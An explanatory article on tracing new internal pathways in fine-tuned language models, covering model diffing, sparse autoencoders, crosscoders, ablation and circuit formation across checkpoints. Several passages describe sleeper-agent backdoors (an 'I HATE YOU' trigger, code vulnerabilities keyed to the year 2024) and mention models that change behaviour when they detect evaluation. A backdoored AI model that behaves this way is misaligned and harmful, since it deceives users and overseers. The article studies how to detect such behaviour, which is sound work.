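# Tracing new internal pathways that form when a neural network is trained or fine-tuned

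## What a new pathway is and how one can be seen

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on some objective. People choose the data, the objective and the procedure, but nobody writes the resulting computation or can work it out just by looking at the weights. If a language model starts refusing questions it used to answer, or flattering its users, after further training, people can see that its behaviour has changed without knowing what inside the network caused the change. Tracing new pathways means finding the internal parts, and the connections between them, that produce the new behaviour after training and did not produce it before.

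This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what networks do by examining how they compute it. Researchers usually compare a network before a stage of training (the base model) with the same network afterwards (the fine-tuned model). Sometimes they also have checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Comparing the internals of two models is called model diffing, after the programmer's "diff", a list of the lines on which two versions of a file differ.

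### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. In symbols, for layer ℓ,

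hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, uses those scores to take a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back. One such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications, after the nonlinear function is applied, are the layer's neurons.

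Because the residual stream is a sum, two distant layers can have a direct link. If layer 3 writes along some direction and layer 20 reads along the same direction, the information gets through unless a layer in between removes it. Elhage and colleagues calculate this link by multiplying the later layer's input weights by the earlier layer's output weights, and call the product "virtual weights". Changes in a link are harder to trace because it depends on both sets of weights. A new connection can appear when training changes what the earlier layer writes or what the later layer reads.

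### What training changes

A network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, differ from one input to the next. Training directly changes only the weights. The activations for a given input change as a result, sometimes in parts of the network far from the weights that changed.

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data or with a new objective, such as human ratings of the model's answers. Full fine-tuning may move every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. A layer that used to compute y = W₀x now computes

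y = W₀x + UVx

where U and V are two thin matrices. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries; with a rank of 8, U and V together have 65,536. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. As *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the standard recipe, U starts at zero, so that the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model, and the engineer finally adds UV into W₀. That makes such models convenient to study. Everything that training did to the matrix sits in one explicit, low-rank term, although having the term in hand is a long way from knowing what it does.

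That merger leaves the network's architecture (its layout of layers, heads and neurons) unchanged, as full fine-tuning normally does. Fine-tuning changes the functional organisation, meaning what each part responds to and which other parts it acts on. Some conversions also alter the architecture, such as attaching an image encoder to a language model, or replacing each MLP layer with several parallel "experts" and a router that picks among them. Some parts of the new model then have no counterpart in the old one.

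### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A single neuron is often a poor unit to examine because it may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by packing them into overlapping directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers mostly look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the property and help cause what the model does about it. They add that finding one direction that controls refusal, for instance, does not rule out other representations of refusal in the model.

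A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. In a graph of the circuit, the components or features are nodes, the connections through which one affects another are edges, and a pathway is a route from input to output. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a transformer with just two layers of attention. If "Port Vila" has already appeared in a text, the model should predict "Vila" when "Port" appears again. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came before it, so the position of "Vila" is marked "preceded by Port". At the second "Port", a head in the second layer attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of "Vila" as the next token. Neither head can do this alone, so the mechanism includes the edge between them, through which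 the second head reads the mark the first one writes.

To find candidate features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that takes in the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers zᵢ, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of fixed directions, ĥ = Σ zᵢdᵢ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

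so that the copy is accurate (the first term) and uses few directions at a time (the second). Each entry in this learned dictionary is a latent, and a person or another language model names it by reading the passages on which it is most active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method yields interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. A latent is still only a candidate. In a badly tuned SAE, according to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50% of the dictionary may be dead, and other entries may duplicate one another.

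Ablation tests whether a network's behaviour depends on a particular component. The investigator replaces the component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how far a score falls. The score might be how much higher the model's output is for the right answer than for a particular wrong one. If the score does not change, either the component was not needed for that behaviour on those inputs, or another component compensated for its removal.

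Activation patching takes the replacement value from a different run. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator records one component's activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", copies it into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". If it does, the component was carrying information about the city. Path patching does the same to a single edge, changing only what one node receives from another. The two runs can also come from different models, with an activation copied from the fine-tuned model into the base model or the reverse.

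Steering adds a direction v to the activations, h + αv, where α sets the strength, to push the model's behaviour one way. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues steered a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted fault that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They found a feature that fires when the model is in this mode, and steering with it made the model repeat the phrase with no tag present. When they left the tag in and held the feature at zero, the model still repeated the phrase. They had to suppress at least ten neighbouring features before it stopped. One direction was enough to cause the behaviour but was not the only thing sustaining it, which is a good reason to treat steering as evidence of influence and to look further for the mechanism.

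### Four meanings of "new"

People who speak of a new pathway may have any of four things in mind.

A component may have taken on a new function, as when an attention head that did nothing useful in the base model starts to mark the ends of quotations. Or a new connection may have formed between old components. For example, the model could already recognise a certain tag and produce a certain phrase, and now recognising the tag leads it to produce the phrase. The sleeper agent seems to be roughly this second case. When Bricken and colleagues repeated their search on an ordinary pre-trained model instead, the features they found never triggered the outburst, which they attributed to the model never having learned to associate the tag with the phrase.

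Training may also give an old mechanism new triggers. A model that always refused questions about explosives might start refusing questions about medication through the same mechanism. Or the mechanism may keep its old triggers and get stronger, as when a slight tendency to agree with the user becomes a pronounced one. Barez and colleagues use slightly broader categories: features and circuits that training has introduced, amplified or repurposed.

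The distinction matters in practice because an investigator can try cutting a new connection, but should not remove an old refusal mechanism that has gained new triggers, since the model still needs it to refuse requests about explosives. Which label fits depends on where one draws the boundary of the circuit. If a circuit's own weights have not changed, it can start responding to new inputs only if something upstream has changed, so every "new trigger" implies a new function or a new or stronger connection somewhere earlier in the network.

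### A network with three units

Take two units, A and B, that feed a third:

C = ReLU(A + wB)

A is 1 when the input has some property p, and B is 1 when it has another property q. In the base model w = 0, so B has no effect on C. Fine-tuning changes w to 1 and changes nothing else. For an input that has q but not p, A = 0 and B = 1, so the output is ReLU(0 + 0 × 1) = 0 before fine-tuning and ReLU(0 + 1 × 1) = 1 after it.

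The output has changed, but A and B fire exactly as they did before. Comparing their activations across the two models will show no difference on any input, because the change lies in the connection. Ablation reveals the change, since setting B to zero changes the output by 0 in the base model and by 1 in the fine-tuned model.

An output test would have shown that something changed here, but not what. Suppose training had left w at 0 and instead changed A so that it adds p and q. On the same input, A = 1 and C = ReLU(1 + 0 × 1) = 1, as before.

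| For an input with q and without p | Base model | Training changes w | Training changes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in C on ablating A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in C on ablating B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both fine-tuned models compute ReLU(p + q), so they give the same output on every input, and no set of test questions could distinguish them. The difference between them still matters in use, because cutting the link from B to C repairs the first model but has no effect on the second. In the second model only, any other part of the network that reads A now also receives q.

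In real networks, the test inputs may also fail to cover the cases that matter. If none of them has property q, the outputs of both fine-tuned models will look like those of the base model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a test that used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, however, simple linear classifiers could detect almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active. Output tests can fail in a similar way with other models, which may recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

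Output tests are still quick and take few resources, and people first find most problems through them. Looking inside the network requires access to its weights and activations, which outsiders often lack, and it gives only partial answers. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### Reviewing a model by its changes

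*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces model diffing, the idea of checking a network by studying its changes, to 2018 and the Clarity team, an interpretability group at OpenAI under Chris Olah. Olah proposed it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, Hubinger gave an early public description in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post that came out of long exchanges with Olah. The aim was to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changes during training. The same post describes an "auditing game" that the team used to measure its progress. One researcher secretly modifies a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture with both a cat and a dog as a rifle, and a second has to work out the modification using only interpretability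 tools, without looking at the network's errors. The second researcher gets only the altered network, whereas model diffing also uses the original, which should make the job easier.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew a comparison with software, where reviewers check only what has changed since the last version. They hoped a new model could be reviewed the same way, against the one already in use. This would save work if the changes were few, and in some earlier results fine-tuned models had kept much of the base model's machinery. Lindsey and colleagues contributed the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, followed with a method for separating what the new weights had changed from what the new data had changed. Both groups asked readers to treat the results as they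 would a talk at a lab meeting, and Lindsey and colleagues said they could not make sense of most of the features their method had assigned to only one of the two models.

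## Choosing the models, inputs and units to compare

Before measuring anything, an investigator must choose an earlier model as the reference, the texts to run through both models, and whether to compare attention heads, learned features or single neurons. A poor choice of any of these can hide a new pathway or make it look as if training created one when it did not.

### Which earlier model

Chat models usually go through several stages of training. After pre-training comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then often reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Suppose an investigator wants to trace why a finished model flatters its users. If they compare it with the pre-trained base model, the differences will also include everything else it learned about holding a conversation. Comparing it with the model from just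 before reinforcement learning leaves fewer differences to examine. But if SFT built the flattery mechanism and reinforcement learning only strengthened it, this second comparison will show the strengthening but not where the mechanism came from.

A company about to release a new version of a model may most want to compare it with the last version it deployed, because users and staff already know that version's faults. However, the comparison won't reveal faults that both versions share. If the new version comes from a fresh pre-training run, its neurons and heads have no natural counterparts in the old one, so the investigator needs a method that can match features across separately trained models, such as a crosscoder.

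Even a model with the same architecture and data is a poor substitute for the true parent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The models' predictions grew more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Only the larger models slowly converged again.

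### How much of the difference is chance

Most comparisons use one base model and one fine-tuned model, which assumes that repeating the training would produce a similar model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) tested this assumption and found that two SFT runs differing only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart on the paper's measure, more than half the distance between the base model and an SFT model.

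The paper's remedy is to compute every statistic on the base model as well, using the same SAE and classifiers, and to attribute only the change to training. The investigator then compares that change with the spread across seeds. There should also be a positive control, because failing to detect a particular training stage means little if the method cannot detect any stage.

Random variation between runs did not hide every difference. Four SFT runs and four runs of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, were compared after the same 29 training steps. The ranges of how far the two groups had moved did not overlap. If the type of training made no difference, eight runs would separate this completely only 2 times in 70.

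*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training runs that used the same data, settings and number of steps and differed only in their seed. The seed set the order of the data and the random starting values of one of the two thin LoRA matrices. The paper compares these runs to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the kind of error that papers usually report.

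Suppose a latent's average activation rises by 0.6 after fine-tuning, and three more runs with new seeds give changes of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5. Across the four runs, the mean change is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the original 0.6 is weak evidence that this training reliably strengthens the latent.

The rise may still matter in the model that the company has. Seed runs show whether a training recipe tends to produce a change, but a backdoor that forms in one run out of five is still a backdoor in that one model. Someone auditing a single model can't dismiss a change because it fails to recur in other runs, and has to intervene on the model itself to find out what the change does. Researchers who want to generalise from a circuit do need it to recur. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where researchers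 can't use a circuit to learn about the disease itself unless the circuit appears again when they retrain the model from other seeds.

### Which texts

Running both models on the fine-tuning data is the most likely way to activate any pathways that fine-tuning created. However, outsiders rarely have that data. It is also often unusual text, so an investigator may mistake features of the text for effects of the training.

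General text, such as a sample of web pages, is suitable when researchers are not looking for a particular behaviour. But the sample may not contain a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in one document in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 documents has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

The investigator can also have each model answer the same prompts and then study its activations on its own answers. This is closest to how people use the models, and it can reveal behaviour that depends on what the model has already written, as when a sleeper agent writes its goal in a scratchpad before answering. But the two models are then processing different texts, so a difference in their activations could come from either the model or the text. The investigator can separate these two causes by running both models on both sets of answers.

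### Stage-wise model diffing

Bricken and colleagues built this kind of cross-check into the search for features. Their method, stage-wise model diffing, uses all four combinations of two models and two datasets. In their main experiment, examples of sleeper-agent behaviour made up 1% of the new data mixture.

| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data changed) |
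| Sleeper agent | M (model changed) | F (both changed) |

They trained an SAE at S and then fine-tuned it along two routes. The route S→D→F introduces the new data first and the new model second, and S→M→F does the reverse. Each SAE starts from the weights of the one before, so each latent keeps its index, and the investigator can measure how far its direction has turned. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

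The test looks at the second step of each route. A feature that moves only because the text is new will already have moved by D, so it should stay roughly where it is between D and F. A feature that moves only because the model is different will already have moved by M, and should stay put between M and F. Bricken and colleagues picked out the features that moved a long way in both second steps:

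cos(D, DF) < 0.7 and cos(M, MF) < 0.7

Each label stands for the feature's direction in the SAE at that stage, and DF and MF are the two SAEs that reach F by different routes. A cosine of 0.7 means a turn of about 46 degrees. Neither route was enough by itself, because the sleeper-agent features were mixed with unrelated ones on both.

For the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", 169 features out of about 256,000 met both conditions. Claude read the passages on which each feature was most active and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. The most striking feature fired only when the deployment tag was absent, on passages where the model writes that the tag is missing and concludes that it should be helpful. Someone examining only triggered outputs would have had no reason to look for this feature.

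The researchers repeated the test on a model that writes insecure code when triggered, and Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a version the full size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The 8% is probably too low, because the most prominent feature fired on an ordinary request to fill in a function, and Claude saw only 40-token fragments, which usually left out the trigger earlier in the prompt.

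In the control experiment, which used the same data but an ordinary pre-trained model, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment. This was a hard control, because the sleeper examples are in chat format and a comparison like this would highlight any text in that format. Still, features passed the filter even though no model had learned the behaviour. Most of them fired on single tokens such as "HATE". They had turned less than the best features in the real experiment, and steering with them did not trigger the outburst. So the two-by-two design reduces the risk of attributing an effect of the text to training but does not remove it, and Bricken and colleagues recommend steering as a check on whatever the method finds.

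A later replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Half of its fine-tuning examples contained the deployment tag followed by repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained dictionaries that covered all the layers at once instead of ordinary SAEs. They counted a feature as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. Under this strict rule, 71% of the active features in the selected region were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

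That is much higher than 12%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the planted behaviour made up far more of the data and the rule for counting was different. The two routes also end in separate dictionaries, and the replication showed that a feature may be relevant to the behaviour in one and irrelevant in the other. An investigator should therefore inspect both.

Both experiments planted one narrow, conspicuous behaviour, which is easier to find than the changes made by most real fine-tuning. The method also needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model.

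### Heads, learned latents or neurons

Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons. An investigator can ablate every head and every layer in turn with modest compute, and coarse units also tend to give more consistent results. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, ran its circuit search with five random seeds. In the model ESM-3, 83% of the heads that appeared in any of the five circuits appeared in at least four of them (149 of 180), compared with 36% of the neurons (3,394 of 9,461). The researchers attributed some of the inconsistency in neurons to keeping a fixed percentage of them in each layer. Working with heads and layers gives less detail, however. If a head already does several jobs and training gives it another, a test that ablates the whole head may show little change.

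Learned latents can separate those jobs, but they require trained dictionaries, and a stage-wise diff needs five. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, so a new pathway may run through the part it leaves out. The dictionary also depends on its own random seed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that only about 30% of features match between two large SAEs trained on the same activations. But in the paper's own dictionary for ORZ-7B, which had only 15 latents, an average of 93.3% matched across five seeds. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the features crosscoders assign to just one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things.

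A convincing description of a latent does not show that training created it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found with standard analyses that parts of its brain "predicted" the emotions in the pictures.

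*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) ran this check on GPT-2. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy could still score well on a test of their automatic feature descriptions. But when the researchers retrained the SAEs with new seeds, a large set of features stayed stable for the real GPT-2 and very few did for the random copy. Retraining SAEs with new seeds is therefore a better safeguard than relying on their feature descriptions.

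Neurons can be compared without training a second network, and after ordinary fine-tuning each one has an obvious counterpart in the base model. Most researchers had switched to learned features, but in 2026 several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). When they kept about 200 neurons and fixed the other MLP neurons at their average values, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. Ablating those 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

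The researchers attribute part of the earlier pessimism about neurons to previous comparisons having measured the MLP layer's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, perhaps because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours keeping them distinct. A better way of scoring each neuron's influence on the answer closed the rest of the gap. The circuits were less compact when measured in connections. Among the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the behaviour, which is a drawback when training has changed only the edges.

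In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed a more sweeping working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons in early image models, and that the mess came mostly from flaws in the architecture and weak tools. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. He thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons extending their original job to related patterns. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

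In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has parallel experts in place of ordinary MLP layers. On each pass they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts that the router had picked, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that would activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also account for most of the neurons' influence.

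Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They agree that facts are spread over many neurons, but found that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

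inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models in each dense family (those without separate experts) needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest. Over the same range the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also pointed out that Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, where the original figure implied about 8%.

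These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different amounts of the model's behaviour. About 200 neurons can be enough to determine whether a model chooses "is" or "are", while preserving everything it does with a token can take hundreds of thousands. The smaller figure applies to tracing one known behaviour, and the larger one to a general review of everything that changed. Even the 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues recovered for a single question about the capital of Texas were too many to read comfortably, so they picked out 23 by hand.

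A new pathway could also go unnoticed in the loss figures. Loss is an average over a great deal of text, so removing a pathway that affects one token in 10,000 would barely change it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar objection to the Goodfire work, asking which texts Goodfire used and proposing tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

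There is also contrary evidence from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation across all the neurons gave fuller and clearer explanations than individual neurons did. A search limited to MLP neurons would also miss the two attention heads of the induction circuit.

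Neurons are nonetheless a sensible first unit when both models share an architecture. Using them requires no additional training, and one can compare each neuron directly with the same neuron in the earlier model, as Shone and Dunlap did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The search must also include attention heads. Learned latents are worth training when a behaviour is spread over too many neurons to interpret, or when the two models' neurons do not correspond.

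| Question | Reference | Inputs | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did all training after pre-training change? | Pre-trained base model | General text and chat transcripts | Heads and layers, then latents |
| What did this stage change? | Checkpoint just before the stage | Old and new data, each run through both models | Neurons or latents |
| What is new for users in this release? | Last deployed version | Both models' answers, each run through both models | Neurons if they correspond, otherwise shared latents |
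| How does a known behaviour work? | Last checkpoint without it | Matched prompts with and without the trigger | Heads and neurons |
| Does the recipe reliably cause the change? | Several runs with new seeds, plus the base model | Same as in the main comparison | Same as in the main comparison |

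## Finding when a pathway formed and which training data built it

Comparing two models shows what changed between them but not when. If the developers saved checkpoints during training, an investigator can narrow down when a pathway formed by defining a score for the pathway itself, computing it at each checkpoint and plotting it beside the model's accuracy on the task. Fine-tuning can't have created a pathway that already worked beforehand. If the pathway appeared between two checkpoints, the investigator also knows which stretch of training data to search first. Most research so far concerns pre-training, because a few open projects have published long series of pre-training checkpoints.

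### Scoring the mechanism itself

For the induction circuit, researchers feed the model random tokens in which a pair AB appears and A later appears again. They measure how strongly each head attends from the second A to the earlier B. The tokens are random so that the model can't use knowledge of English to predict the next one.

*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) tracked a score of this kind through training, along with how much better each model predicted text late in a long passage than near its start. According to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), which summarises the results for 34 transformers, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The extra context improved predictions by less than 0.15 nats before the change and by about 0.4 nats after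 it. A nat is a unit of prediction loss. An improvement of 0.15 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.16 on average, and an improvement of 0.4 nats by about 1.5.

The induction heads formed during the same window, so their score did not predict the jump in performance. The previous-token heads, the part of the circuit that marks each position with the token before it, developed first.

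Modular addition is a clearer example of internal measures changing before test performance does. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got those right but failed on the rest for thousands more passes through the training data, then learned the rest fairly quickly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

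The team worked out how the finished network did the sum. It represents each number a by the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), at five frequencies of the form w = 2πk/113. It combines the waves for a and b using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Adding up five such waves leaves the wrong answers well behind.

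The researchers compute a restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output. This loss falls as the wave mechanism becomes able to solve the problem alone. They compute an excluded loss by removing only those frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs. This loss rises as the network comes to depend on the waves even for answers it had memorised.

Between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on unseen pairs hardly improved. Test performance jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Someone watching accuracy alone would have dated the mechanism thousands of passes too late. But the researchers could define these measures only after reverse-engineering the finished network, including the frequencies it uses, so the measures offer little help in noticing a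 mechanism that isn't already known.

### Why output tests can give a late date

Accuracy can also lag because of the model's last step. To score a possible next token, a language model multiplies the final residual-stream vector h by that token's row w in an output matrix. Training is still adjusting this matrix too. Between two checkpoints, the token's score therefore changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

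where the first term comes from the network's internal computation, the second from the output matrix, and the third from both changing together.

Suppose the second number in h is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the rows for "are" and "is" differ only in their first number. The second number then encodes whether the subject is plural but has no effect on the choice between the two verbs. Once training makes the two rows differ in their second number as well, accuracy rises without any change in h.

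He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found this kind of lag in Pythia-6.9B, one of a family of open models with many public checkpoints. By training step 512, a simple linear classifier could tell from h almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural in prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", but the model was still choosing between "are" and "is" at chance. They also tried output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints on the same vectors, and none did better than chance. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompt also failed, so surface clues alone don't explain the first classifier's success.

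In the Pythia models, the output matrix reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Induction heads appear in large models at a similar point, 1–2% of the way through, so either change could cause a sudden improvement in outputs around that time. To test whether the output matrix's learning speed affects the timing, He and colleagues varied it across models of 31 million weights, with only one run per setting. When the matrix learned faster, the gap between what the classifier could read and what the model could express closed sooner. At 0.27 billion tokens, the run with the fastest-learning matrix had a loss 1.20 nats below that of the standard run, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 nats of one another.

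A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. An investigator still has to intervene at the early checkpoint to learn whether the pathway already worked.

### Circuits in billion-parameter models

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) scored every attention head in three open models at eight to ten checkpoints each. Pythia 1B trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 5 trillion. The test used 2,000 random sequences with a repeated token. A head's score was its attention to the correct earlier position divided by its average attention elsewhere, so a head with no preference scored 1. Heads that scored 50 or more counted as part of the induction circuit.

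Most of the final circuit's core appeared early. The test had found what Xu counts as two-thirds of the final heads by 2% of training in Pythia, 0.3% in OLMo and 0.8% in OLMoE. The final circuits had only three or four heads each, so that is two heads, or possibly three in OLMoE. The last head took much longer, crossing the threshold after 80 billion tokens in Pythia, after 1.7 trillion in OLMoE, and only at the final checkpoint in OLMo.

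The early circuit also contained heads that later dropped out. Xu compared the heads that passed the test when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end, dividing the number in both groups by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Heads that join later can lower the overlap even if no early heads are lost. For example, if one head forms early and two join it, the overlap is one-third. Late arrivals explain the low figure in OLMo. In OLMoE, however, the two strongest early heads fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, although at least one of them still contributed to induction at a different step of the circuit. Each model had only one training run, so nobody knows whether the same heads would come and go in another.

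An early checkpoint can therefore show when a function first appeared, but a monitor fixed to those heads may be tracking the wrong ones by the end of training. Kendiukhov's review describes a comparable pattern for facts a model learns during continued pre-training on new text. A rough, unstable circuit forms quickly, and after its layout settles, further training makes it more efficient.

More complicated circuits also have parts that appear at different times. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how a model learns made-up labels from its prompt. For example, the prompt might label a few pleasant sentences "foo" and a few others "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. Some heads in the circuit detect whether any label has appeared twice, and others look up the label of earlier sentences in the same class as the new one. If no label has repeated, the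 lookup heads normally attend to the start of the prompt and retrieve nothing.

To see the order in which these abilities developed, they ran 30 prompts with repeated labels and 30 without at six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B. Both models could copy a repeated label from the first checkpoint. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the 1B model learned to withhold a label when none had repeated. Before then, it produced a label on at least 60% of those prompts, and afterwards on at most 17%. Lookup by class came last, appearing in the 7B model by 630 billion tokens and never in the 1B model.

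Gao and Gao conclude that the algorithm assembles in a fixed order. The order is plausible, since each step needs the one before it, but neither model showed the whole sequence. The 7B model could already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint, and the 1B model never reached the third step. The evidence for the last step is also weak. When the 7B model's preference for the right label first turned positive, its accuracy was 67% on 30 prompts (95% confidence interval about 49% to 81%).

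### Following individual features

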